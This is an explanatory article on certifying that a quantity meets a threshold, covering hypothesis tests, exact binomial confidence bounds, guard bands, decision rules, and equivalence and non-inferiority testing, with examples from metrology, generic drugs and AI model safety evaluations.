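# Certifying that a threshold has been met: confidence intervals, null hypotheses and the burden of proof

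## What does it mean to certify that a threshold has been met?

Certifying that a threshold has been met means stating, based on evidence, that a quantity lies on the permitted side of a limit. The quantity may be the sulfur content of an oil shipment, the share of radioactive sources that a detector misses, or the share of requests to which a language model gives a harmful answer. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary standard for this kind of work, calls this attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the standard's definition of the term as a statement, based on a decision, that fulfilment of the requirements "has been demonstrated". Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party.

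Showing that a threshold has been met is hard because an assessor can seldom observe the quantity itself. The assessor tests a sample instead, and a second sample of the same size would almost certainly give a different figure. Assessors use statistics to decide how strong a conclusion a single sample can support.

### True value, estimate and threshold

The true value is the figure that endless testing under the same conditions would give, and the estimate is the figure that a finite test gives. The threshold is the stated limit that the true value must not exceed, or must reach. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, defines an item as conforming if its true value lies within the limits, and treats the measurement only as evidence for deciding whether it does. An estimate that meets the threshold therefore does not guarantee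 that the true value meets it. For example, a system that fails in 3 per cent of a test's cases may have a true failure rate of 2 per cent or 6 per cent.

Claims about thresholds come in three forms, and ISO's *Statistical methods* (2003), a standard on checking conformity with limits, has examples of the first two. An "at most" claim sets a ceiling, such as the requirement that the sulfur in a shipment of crude oil be no greater than 2 per cent by mass. An "at least" claim sets a floor, such as the requirement that no less than 99 per cent of a lot of bitumen dissolve in kerosene. Floors and ceilings are interchangeable for a proportion, since succeeding at least 95 per cent of the time is the same as failing at most 5 per cent of the time. An "equal to" claim asserts a particular figure (the claimed value), such as a labelled weight or a stated accuracy. Unlike the other two, it is false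 if the true value differs from the figure in either direction, and no finite test can rule out a very small difference.

The standard also keeps the threshold separate from measurement uncertainty. Drafters must not build the uncertainty into the limit, and testers must report it with the result. A decision rule then sets how the threshold and the uncertainty combine into a verdict. *Decision rule in conformity assessment*, an entry in the dictionary of the international chemistry union IUPAC, defines this as a documented rule for taking uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting an item.

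Suppose that a system must fail in at most 5 per cent of cases. An assessor runs it on independent cases, all drawn in the same way from those it will meet in use, and counts the failures. Three possible results are 6 failures in 200 trials, 12 in 400, and 18 in 200. The first two give an estimated failure rate of 3 per cent, and the third gives 9 per cent. Only the second is enough to certify the system under the usual 5 per cent standard of error. The rest of this section works through the arithmetic that explains why.

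### Hypotheses and the two kinds of error

A hypothesis test sets two statements against each other. The null hypothesis stands unless the data give strong evidence against it, and the alternative hypothesis is what the assessor concludes if the null hypothesis falls. Let the null hypothesis here be that the system fails in more than 5 per cent of cases, so that anyone who wants the certificate must show otherwise. (An assessor could instead presume compliance and look for proof of a violation, which shifts the burden of proof.)

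With this null hypothesis, the assessor can make two kinds of error. A false pass, which quality engineers call consumer's risk, is a finding of compliance where there is none. A false fail, or producer's risk, is a failure to find compliance where it exists. The significance level, a concept from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is the largest probability of a false pass (rejecting a true null hypothesis) that the assessor will accept. The assessor sets it before seeing any data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the significance level describes the long-run share of errors over repeated samples and does not apply to any single result. The customary level is 5 per cent, which matches the threshold in the example only by coincidence. The threshold limits how often the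 system fails, whereas the significance level limits how often the assessor passes systems that do not comply.

With 200 trials and a true failure rate of exactly 5 per cent, the expected number of failures is 10. Under the binomial distribution (the law for counts in independent trials with a constant chance of failure), the probability of 6 or fewer is 12.4 per cent. That probability would be lower at any higher true rate, so it is enough to test against 5 per cent. A system exactly at the limit would produce a result this good about one time in eight, which is above the significance level, so the null hypothesis is not rejected.

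With 12 failures in 400, the corresponding probability is 3.6 per cent. That is below 5 per cent, so the assessor rejects the null hypothesis and finds compliance. The estimated failure rate is still 3 per cent, but luck is less likely to produce a rate this low over twice as many trials.

With 18 failures in 200, the sensible null hypothesis is the opposite one, that the system complies. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the probability of 18 or more failures would be 1.2 per cent, so the assessor rejects that hypothesis and finds a violation.

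The tester can use these probabilities to set cut-offs before testing starts. With 200 trials, the system passes if it fails at most 4 times; with 400, at most 12 times. The cut-offs determine the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false by a stated amount. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes the 200-trial test about 95 per cent of the time. A system with a true rate of 3 per cent also complies, but it passes only 28 per cent of the time, so its false-fail probability is 72 per cent. Doubling the trials to 400 raises its chance of passing to 58 per cent.

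This is harsh on compliant systems, and ISO openly accepts that. According to the standard's introduction, keeping the risk of a false pass small means tolerating a possibly large risk that an item which only just conforms will not be declared conforming. The aim is a declaration that later, more precise measurements would not overturn.

If the assessor instead presumes compliance, a test with low power can pass an instrument that falls short of the threshold. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a technical note from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a detector that must find its target at least 95 per cent of the time and is tested in 20 trials. The null hypothesis is that the detector meets this requirement, and the test rejects it only if the detector succeeds 16 times or fewer. A detector that truly succeeds 90 per cent of the time then passes with probability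 0.87, one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time with probability 0.41, and one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time with probability 0.11. Passing therefore does not prove that the detector meets the requirement. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that data which fit one hypothesis will usually fit many rival hypotheses too.

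### Confidence intervals and the exact bound

A test gives a yes-or-no result for one threshold. A confidence interval gives more information. It is a range computed from the data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, which is 95 per cent for a 95 per cent interval. Greenland and colleagues note that this percentage describes the method over many uses, not any one interval. When only one direction matters, the assessor can instead use a one-sided confidence bound, which is a single upper or lower limit for the true value. An upper bound can support an "at most" claim, while a lower bound can support an "at least" claim or show that a system exceeds a maximum.

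The standard method for constructing a confidence interval from a count of failures goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934). *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* included charts for reading off the limits. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation.

The upper bound can be found by trying different candidates for the true failure rate. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the probability of 6 or fewer failures in 200 would be 61 per cent. At a rate of 4 per cent the probability is 31 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is the 12.4 per cent found earlier. The probability keeps falling as the candidate rate rises, and it reaches 5 per cent at a rate of 5.83 per cent, which is the upper bound. The assessor rejects higher rates because they would make the probability of so few failures lower than the chosen cutoff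 of 5 per cent.

In symbols, let *x* be the number of failures in *n* trials and α the permitted error, here 0.05. The upper bound *U* is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

The left side is the probability of *x* or fewer failures at a true rate of *U*. The lower bound *L* uses the other tail, the probability of *x* or more:

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^{i}(1-L)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

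By convention, the lower bound is 0 when nothing fails, and the upper bound is 1 when everything does. Software computes *U* directly as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, and *L* as the α quantile of one with parameters *x* and *n* − *x* + 1. Before such software was common, testers used printed tables. *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions* (Faust, 1990), compiled for the US Air Force, contains the two 200-trial results. Solving the equations for all three gives the following.

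| Failures / trials | Estimate | Probability of a result at least this extreme if the true rate is 5% | One-sided 95% bound that decides | Two-sided 90% interval | Finding against a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 200 | 3% | 12.4% (6 or fewer) | upper, 5.83% | 1.31% to 5.83% | neither compliance nor violation shown |
| 12 / 400 | 3% | 3.6% (12 or fewer) | upper, 4.81% | 1.74% to 4.81% | compliance shown |
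| 18 / 200 | 9% | 1.2% (18 or more) | lower, 5.90% | 5.90% to 13.05% | violation shown |

The result of 6 failures in 200 trials is inconclusive because the confidence interval contains the threshold. The same is true for any count from 5 to 15 failures in 200 trials.

### Why the test and the bound always agree

The test and the bound lead to the same finding in each row of the table because a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level finds compliance if, and only if, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is no higher than the threshold. The test finds compliance when the probability of so few failures would be 5 per cent or less if the true rate were at the threshold. The bound is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5 per cent. Since the probability falls as the rate rises, it is 5 per cent or less at the threshold only when the bound is at or below the threshold, and always when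 it is.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, state this equivalence as a formal proposition and apply it to AI systems that abstain from answering unless they appear reliable enough. The number of trials, the threshold and the error level determine the pass mark, so they can calculate the chance of earning a certificate for any assumed true error rate before collecting the data. In 432 simulated settings, the calculated chance differed from the observed frequency by 0.00067 on average.

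The link to two-sided intervals causes more trouble in practice. A two-sided 90 per cent interval allows 5 per cent error at each end, so its ends are the one-sided 95 per cent lower and upper bounds. A 95 per cent interval allows only 2.5 per cent at each end and is wider. For 12 failures in 400, the 90 per cent interval ends at 4.8 per cent, below the threshold, while the 95 per cent interval extends to about 5.2 per cent and includes it. An assessor who wants a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level but uses the 95 per cent interval unintentionally halves the permitted risk of a false pass. Either standard is defensible, but a decision rule that requires "95 per cent confidence" without specifying one side or two does not determine whether this system passes.

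### What exactness buys, and its price

Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimate. For 6 failures in 200, its one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 0.03 + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or 4.98 per cent, so the system passes. But a system whose true failure rate was exactly at the 5 per cent limit would produce 6 or fewer failures in 12.4 per cent of tests. The risk of a false pass would therefore be well over twice the 5 per cent implied by the stated confidence.

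The error tends to be worst for proportions near 0 or 1, which is where safety thresholds usually lie. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives this as its reason for using the exact method to bound the failure probability of AI control policies whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same interval to the rate of harmful outputs and encounters one of the interval's limitations, which is that the lower bound is zero whenever a sample contains no harmful output, however large the sample.

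Some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage never drops below the stated level, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). These intervals are usually more cautious than that level requires. Failures come in whole numbers, so the assessor can seldom set a cut-off that gives exactly the permitted error. In the 200-trial test, a system at the limit has a 2.6 per cent chance of passing with a cut-off of 4 failures and a 6.2 per cent chance with a cut-off of 5, which is more than the permitted error. The assessor therefore has to use 4, and some compliant systems fail as a result.

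Exactness also depends on the trials being independent and having the same chance of failure, as the binomial distribution assumes. *CORE-RL* makes this an explicit condition of its guarantee. Two hundred near-copies of a single case would give the same 5.83 per cent but far less information about the system.

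## What follows when the confidence interval contains the threshold?

When the confidence interval contains the threshold, the data are compatible with both compliance and violation, so they show neither. Whether the product is certified then depends on the decision rule. Given the same 6 failures in 200 trials, one assessor can certify the product and another can refuse, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

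### Three positions and four rules

The three earlier results illustrate the three positions an interval can take relative to a 5 per cent threshold. The interval for 12 failures in 400 trials lies wholly on the compliant side, and the interval for 18 in 200 lies wholly on the non-compliant side. (The 2022 edition of ISO's standard on checking conformity counts an interval as compliant even if one end exactly touches the threshold.) The interval for 6 failures in 200 contains the threshold.

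When the interval contains the threshold, an assessor can refuse to find compliance, decide by the point estimate, treat the system as compliant, or declare the result inconclusive and test again. The table applies each rule to the 200-trial test. The last three columns give the probability that a system passes, given its true failure rate.

| Rule | Failures allowed in 200 trials | Verdict on 6 failures | Verdict on 14 failures | Passes if true rate is 3% | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if true rate is 10% |
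|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse compliance | 4 | fail | fail | 28% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |
| Point estimate | 10 | pass | fail | 96% | 58% | 0.8% |
| Benefit of the doubt | 15 | pass | pass | over 99.9% | 96% | 14% |
| Inconclusive, test again | 4, or 12 in 400 after a second round | test again | test again | 61% | 5.2% | under 0.01% |

### Refusing compliance, and the guard band

Under the strictest rule, a system passes only if its whole interval lies on the compliant side. Holst, Thyregod and Wilrich (2001) recommended this rule in *On Conformity Testing and the Use of Two Stage Procedures*, and ISO's standard later adopted it. They also advised against including measurement uncertainty in the limit itself, because the limit would then have to change whenever the measuring method did.

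Laboratories usually apply the strict rule through a guard band, which is a margin between the threshold and the worst measured value that they will accept. The arithmetic is in ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). ILAC was the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories. Its successor took over in January 2026 and, according to UKAS (2026), the UK's national accreditation body, has since reissued the guidelines in a technically equivalent form. For a threshold *T* that is a maximum, the acceptance limit *A* is

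$$A = T - w, \qquad w = k\,u$$

Here *w* is the guard band and *u* is the standard uncertainty, meaning the standard deviation of the likely measurement error. The multiplier *k* depends on the risk of a false pass that the parties will tolerate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, *k* is 1.645 for a risk of 5 per cent, 1.96 for 2.5 per cent and 2.58 for 0.5 per cent. When the threshold is a minimum, the laboratory adds the guard band instead of subtracting it.

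UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) gives the example of a Zener diode, an electronic component whose breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 volts. The standard uncertainty is 0.05 volts and the tolerated risk is 0.5 per cent. The guard band is therefore 2.58 × 0.05, or 0.13 volts, and the acceptance limit is −5.53 volts. A diode that measures −5.47 volts is on the permitted side of the threshold but inside the guard band, so it fails. With an instrument twice as precise, the guard band would shrink to 0.06 volts and the same reading would pass.

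Counts of failures behave in much the same way. The strict rule allows 4 failures in 200 trials, a measured rate of 2 per cent, which leaves a guard band of 3 percentage points below the 5 per cent threshold. With 400 trials it allows 12 failures, or 3 per cent, and the guard band narrows to 2 points.

A result may pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement, so that they can't choose a rule to get the verdict they want.

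### Going by the point estimate

An assessor can instead ignore the interval and compare the estimate directly with the threshold. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, which uses a guard band of zero. ILAC also calls it "shared risk", because an item measured exactly at the limit may have a 50 per cent chance of being on the wrong side.

The rule treats both sides evenly, and when the measurement is precise the choice of rule will seldom matter. But its error rate depends on how precise the measurement is. A system that completes 5 trials without failing has an estimated failure rate of zero and passes, although its one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 45 per cent. ISO's *Water quality* (2008), a guide to using sampling data in decisions, has an example in which eight water samples give a mean of 101 mg/l with confidence limits of 46 and 156. The water would pass on its estimate if the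 legal limit were 110 and fail if it were 90, though the samples are too few to support either verdict.

UKAS allows simple acceptance only alongside a constraint on the uncertainty, such as a maximum that the laboratory and the customer agree in advance. For a failure rate, the natural equivalent is a minimum number of trials. Suppose a value must lie between −1 and 1 and the measured value is 0.5. Under simple acceptance with no constraint, the item passes whether the standard uncertainty is 0.1, 2 or 10, although at 10 the measurement provides almost no information about the item. Some laboratories defend this practice by saying that the customer has accepted the risk of ignoring uncertainty, but UKAS rejects the argument because the customer cannot accept a risk when no one has worked out how large it is.

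The same omission appears in writing on AI safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its example of statistical reasoning is a system that counts as acceptable for deployment because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example gives neither a sample size nor an interval.

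Suppose, for example, that the score is a simple failure rate, estimated at 18 per cent. If it came from 9 failures in 50 trials, the upper bound would be 29.3 per cent, which is above the threshold. With 18 failures in 100 trials it would be 25.5 per cent, still just above. Only with 36 in 200 would the test show compliance, because the upper bound would then be 23.1 per cent.

Lee and colleagues do ask for confidence intervals elsewhere in the paper, and their reusable pattern for threshold claims requires developers to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. They also report computing intervals in their own case study, in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. The two reviewers' decisions were inconsistent in 2.8 per cent of 200 synthetic cases, against a threshold of 5 per cent, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the result was within tolerance.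 This case is very close to the running example. If each case was simply consistent or inconsistent, 2.8 per cent of 200 is between 5 and 6 cases, and the exact upper bound is between 5.2 and 5.8 per cent, which makes the result inconclusive. A graded measure of inconsistency could give a narrower interval.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Under the most lenient rule, a system passes unless the data show a violation. The guard band now lies beyond the threshold, so the acceptance limit is *T* + *w*. Metrologists call this rule guarded rejection and the strict rule guarded acceptance. According to Čop (2023), in *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories*, guarded rejection is usually meant to ensure that there is evidence of a violation before anyone takes negative action. Police apply this rule when they subtract a margin from a driver's measured speed before issuing a fine.

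In the running example, the system passes with up to 15 failures in 200 trials, a measured rate of 7.5 per cent. An assessor's report that this rate is "not significantly above the limit" would be true, but it would not be evidence of compliance, because the assessor could say the same of almost any system after a small enough test.

Less testing makes passing easier. Like the detector in the NIST example, a system with a true failure rate of 10 per cent, twice the limit, has an 87 per cent chance of passing a test of 20 trials. With 200 trials, that chance falls to 14 per cent.

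| Trials | Failures that show a violation | Chance that a system with a 10% failure rate passes | Upper bound for the worst result that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 87% | 34% |
| 50 | 6 | 62% | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| 200 | 16 | 14% | 11% |

The last column shows what a buyer can conclude from knowing only that the system passed a test of this kind. After 20 trials, the buyer can say with the usual 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is no higher than 34 per cent. After 200 trials the figure is 11 per cent, which is still well above the 5 per cent limit.

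A developer that chooses the size of its own test thus has a reason to keep it small. Refusing to certify compliance when the interval contains the threshold reverses the incentive. Under this strict rule, a system with a true failure rate of 2 per cent cannot pass with 20 or 50 trials, even if it never fails in the test. It passes 40 per cent of the time with 100 trials and 63 per cent of the time with 200.

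This is an old problem in environmental regulation, where samples are expensive and readings vary widely from day to day. Qian and Miltner (2018), in *On Abandoning Hypothesis Testing in Environmental Standard Compliance Assessment*, argue that the small samples typical of water-quality monitoring give compliance tests so little power that they often miss violations. As the title suggests, they propose abandoning such tests altogether. A less drastic remedy is to report the interval's upper bound along with the verdict, so that readers can see how little a small test has ruled out.

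### Declaring the result inconclusive and testing again

The remaining option is to accept that the test has not settled the matter and collect more data. ISO recommends a two-stage procedure as the normal way to assess conformity. The assessor tests once and computes the interval. If the interval lies wholly on one side of the limit, the assessment ends. If it contains the limit, the assessor tests again, combines the two results and computes a new interval. If the new interval also contains the limit, the assessor declares the result inconclusive.

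Suppose the system with 6 failures in 200 trials fails 6 times again in a second round of 200. The combined result of 12 failures in 400 trials shows compliance. If the assessor pools the data, a system with 14 failures in the first round cannot show compliance after a second, because the maximum for 400 trials is 12 failures. The second round can only confirm a violation or leave the question open.

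The second stage mainly helps compliant systems that are fairly close to the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 3 per cent passes the single 200-trial test 28 per cent of the time and the two-stage procedure 61 per cent of the time. It would pass a single 400-trial test slightly less often (58 per cent), and the two-stage procedure takes only about 344 trials on average because the system sometimes passes in the first stage.

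The two-stage procedure raises the risk of a false pass because it gives a system that should fail a second chance to pass by luck. A system exactly at the limit passes the two-stage procedure 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for a single test of 200 trials and 3.6 per cent for a single test of 400. ISO acknowledges this and provides a one-stage procedure for cases where the extra risk is unacceptable. The two-stage procedure also allows no further stages. If a developer could run ten separate 200-trial tests and submit only the best, a system at the limit would pass about 24 per cent of the time.

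Laboratories have other ways of marking doubtful results. In one of UKAS's examples, a pressure of up to 120 kilopascals passes, a pressure above 130 fails, and anything in between is retested, provided that the expanded uncertainty (roughly twice the standard uncertainty) is at most 2 kilopascals. ILAC describes a scheme with four verdicts, in which a result inside the threshold but within the guard band is a "conditional pass" and one just outside the threshold is a "conditional fail". Under this scheme, 6 failures in 200 would be a conditional pass and 14 a conditional fail. These labels are more informative than a plain pass or fail, but a buyer may mistake a "conditional pass" for a "pass".

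Testing again also does not remove the need for one of the other rules, because the second result may be inconclusive too and the money for testing will eventually run out. ISO explicitly gives no rules for how to act on an inconclusive result. Meanwhile, the product is either on the market or off it. If it stays on sale until someone shows a violation, it has the benefit of the doubt in practice, whatever the report calls the result. Who should bear that doubt is a policy decision that cannot be derived from the statistics.

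### When is the benefit of the doubt defensible?

A benefit-of-the-doubt finding can still be reasonable, but the assessor should report it as "the test did not show a violation" and give the interval. Saying that the system "meets the threshold" would claim more than the test was designed to show.

The test must also have a good chance of detecting a violation large enough to matter. The parties can decide in advance which true failure rate would be intolerable, then choose enough trials that a system with that rate would almost certainly fail the test. If the intolerable rate is 10 per cent, 20 trials are far too few, and a system with that rate would still pass a 200-trial test one time in seven.

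The lenient rule is much better suited to decisions to punish or to withdraw a product, where a false accusation would do serious harm, than to first-time certification. It is easiest to defend when there is already good evidence of compliance. Suppose a system earned its certificate with 12 failures in 400 trials, and a later spot check finds 8 failures in 200. The spot check alone is inconclusive, since its interval contains the 5 per cent limit. If nothing about the system or its use has changed, the assessor can pool the two tests, and 20 failures in 600 trials still show compliance, so it would be a mistake to withdraw the certificate because of the spot check.

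## Can an interval show that a value equals a claimed one, or is no worse than it?

Many claims are about whether a product matches a stated value or another product, rather than whether it meets a limit. A vendor may claim that its classifier is 90 per cent accurate, a drug company may claim that its generic acts like the original, and an AI developer may claim that its new model is no less safe than the last. People often support such claims by citing a confidence interval that contains the claimed value, or a test that found no significant difference. Both are weak evidence, because a small enough test will produce these results for almost any product.

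Suppose a buyer tests the claim of 90 per cent accuracy on 50 items and counts 45 correct answers. The estimate matches the claim, but the two-sided 90 per cent interval runs from 80.1 to 96.0 per cent, so the data are also compatible with a true accuracy of 82 or 95 per cent. With 1,800 correct answers on 2,000 items, the interval runs from 88.8 to 91.1 per cent.

A buyer who accepts the claim whenever the interval contains 90 per cent will favour the vendor with the smaller test. A system that answers 41 of 50 items correctly (82 per cent) passes because its interval reaches 90.3 per cent. One that answers 1,770 of 2,000 correctly (88.5 per cent) fails because its interval ends at 89.7 per cent, even though its score is much closer to the claimed value.

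### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof because its null hypothesis is that the true and claimed values differ. No finite test can show exact equality, so the parties first agree on an equivalence margin, the largest difference that they consider unimportant. Suppose the claimed accuracy is 90 per cent and they choose a margin of 2 percentage points either side. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level. The first has the null hypothesis that the true accuracy is 88 per cent or lower, and the second that it is 92 per cent or higher. If the data reject both, the tester concludes that the accuracy is equivalent to the claimed value.

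This happens exactly when the whole 90 per cent interval lies between 88 and 92 per cent. A result of 1,800 out of 2,000 meets this condition. No result on 50 items could meet it, because the interval would always be too wide.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. With 8,900 correct answers on 10,000 items, the interval runs from 88.5 to 89.5 per cent, which rules out 90 but lies inside the margin. This happened in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests whether scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a language model, change its scores on safety benchmarks. The paper set a margin of 2 points, which it justifies as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Overall, the ReAct scaffold made a statistically significant difference, but one within the margin. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12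 comparisons showed equivalence.

### Generic drugs, and why the interval is 90 per cent

Regulators of generic drugs have long relied on this method. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the reference product on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers measure each person's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration in the blood. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2001 *Guidance for Industry*, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' geometric means, which are averages on a logarithmic scale. The products are bioequivalent if the interval falls within set limits, usually 80 to 125 per cent, which are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale because 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25. The agency replaced that document in May 2026 with *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026).

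In older guidance reprinted in *General Guidances*, the FDA wrote that standard methodology based on the null hypothesis "is not appropriate to assess bioequivalence". With that methodology, a company could pass by running a small, noisy study that finds no significant difference.

Suppose 24 volunteers complete a study, each person's readings vary by about 20 per cent between occasions, and the measured ratio is 90 per cent. The 90 per cent interval is then 81.6 to 99.3 per cent, and the generic passes. A 95 per cent interval would be 79.9 to 101.3 per cent, and the generic would narrowly fail.

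The 90 per cent interval limits the risk of a false pass to 5 per cent, just as it does for a single threshold. The true ratio cannot be both below 80 and above 125 per cent, so a false pass can come from an error at only one end of the interval. The European Medicines Agency proposes the stricter 95 per cent interval for trials of clinical effect in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which excludes bioequivalence.

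The whole interval must fit inside the limits, so in a study like this one the measured ratio has to be between about 88 and 113 per cent. The limits therefore do not allow a generic to deliver 20 per cent less of the drug. If readings varied by 40 per cent instead of 20, even a measured ratio of 95 per cent would fail, because the interval would run from 78 to 115.

### Non-inferiority and its single margin

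Often a developer needs to show only that a new model is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, since nobody objects if it is safer. A non-inferiority test does this. In *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which describes the test for prediction models, the null hypothesis is that the new model is unacceptably worse. The tester rejects it if the lower confidence bound for the difference in performance (new minus old) is above minus the margin. For failure rates, where higher is worse, the upper bound for the increase must be below the margin.

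The table shows how the three kinds of test treat four possible results, with a margin of 2 points.

| 90% interval for the change in failure rate (points) | Significant difference? | No worse by 2 points or more? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to +1.0 | no | shown | shown |
| −3.0 to +9.0 | no | not shown | not shown |
| +0.4 to +1.6 | yes, worse | shown | shown |
| −4.0 to −1.0 | yes, better | shown | not shown |

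The first result rules out an increase of more than 1 point, while the second allows one of 9 points. Checking only for a significant difference would miss this difference between them.

### Who chooses the margin?

A wide margin lets a product pass even if it is truly worse than its comparator. It also makes the trial cheaper, since doubling the margin cuts the required sample to about a quarter. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that sponsors may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that comparisons of stents and heart valves often used remarkably wide margins, even when the new device had no clear advantage in other respects.

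Drug regulators distinguish two margins. M1 comes from the established drug's advantage over placebo in earlier trials, and a new drug that falls short of the established one by less than M1 is still better than placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect. In an example from the EMA, earlier trials put the established drug's advantage between 10 and 16 points. The largest possible M1 is therefore 10, and a margin of 4 would preserve at least 60 per cent of the effect.

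EFSPI, a European federation of industry statisticians, objected to M2 in comments on an FDA draft, calling the choice subjective and arguing that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. The EMA's draft is partly consistent with this view. It treats superiority to placebo as the typical aim, but calls for a clinically justified margin where a loss of effect could cause serious or irreversible harm. For the safety of AI models, only an M2-type margin makes sense, because there is no placebo to beat. The EMA's draft treats side effects similarly, with a margin that represents an acceptable increase in risk.

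The EMA also guards against sponsors choosing margins that suit them by requiring them to fix the margin before the trial and by not accepting an assumed advantage, such as greater convenience, as a reason for a wider one. If no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, the sponsor should say so instead of defining "an arbitrary achievable margin".

Critics also point out that carelessness can help a product pass. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that cannot distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one will usually fail to show superiority, but may well show non-inferiority. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, even if just 10 per cent of patients cross over to the other treatment, the risk of a false finding can rise from 2.5 per cent to 8 to 10 per cent. The EMA's preferred remedy is to add a third group that receives a placebo, though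 this is often unethical. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, since a grader that misses many violations will make two models look alike.

### Gradual decline

A product can pass every non-inferiority test and still get worse if each version is compared only with the one before it. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. Suppose each new model is truly 1 point less safe than the last, the margin is 2 points, and each model and its predecessor get different verdicts on 12 per cent of prompts. With 10,000 prompts per test, each model has an 89 per cent chance of passing, and there is a 57 per cent chance that five in a row pass. The fifth is then 5 points worse than the original. More testing does not help, because each finding is correct and the mistake is the choice of comparator.

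*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing each margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original drug. The equivalent for software is to keep testing against a fixed early version, or to also require every version to stay within a fixed maximum failure rate.

Biocreep is a more pressing problem for software because developers can update it so often. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates rules for approving such updates. Biocreep occurred regularly under rules without error-rate guarantees. Two policies designed to control the error rate limited biocreep and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

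### Is a new AI model no less safe than its predecessor?

AI developers often support this claim with a test for a difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in May, is one example. OpenAI gave difficult prompts to the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and measured the share of answers that did not violate its content policies. It then applied an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' verdicts differ, to check whether chance could explain why one model passed more of them than the other. OpenAI called the new model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content.

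The score for extremism nevertheless fell from 1.000 to 0.943, and for hate from 0.904 to 0.827. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but its extremism scores fit a set of 53, since 50 safe answers out of 53 is 0.943 and 52 is 0.981. In that case the new model failed on 3 prompts that its predecessor had passed, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Five new failures would have given 0.06 and six 0.03, so at the usual 5 per cent level the test could not have flagged a fall of less than 11 points from a perfect score.

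For a non-inferiority test, OpenAI would have had to state and justify a margin for each category in advance, then show that the upper bound for the increase in failures was below it. The increase cannot exceed the share of prompts on which only the new model fails. With 3 such prompts out of 53, the exact one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on that share is 14 per cent, so the result rules out only an increase of more than 14 points. Even with no new failures, the bound would have been 5.5 points, too high for a margin of 2 or even 5.

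Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts that such paired comparisons need. If the two models are in truth equally safe and their verdicts differ on 3 prompts in 53, about 875 prompts would give an 80 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority within 2 points. (Singh presents the formula as one for two-sided equivalence, which actually needs about 38 per cent more.)

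OpenAI points out that it chose these prompts to be hard, so the failure rates do not represent ordinary use, and it monitors the model after launch. These are reasons to think a decline might do little harm in practice, but they do not show that there was no decline.

The same card makes a weaker argument about bias, where OpenAI writes that it detected no statistically meaningful difference between the models "as their confidence intervals overlap". Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If one model fails on 30 of 600 prompts and another on 50 of a separate 600, the 95 per cent intervals overlap, at 3.4 to 7.1 per cent and 6.2 to 10.8 per cent, but a direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.02.

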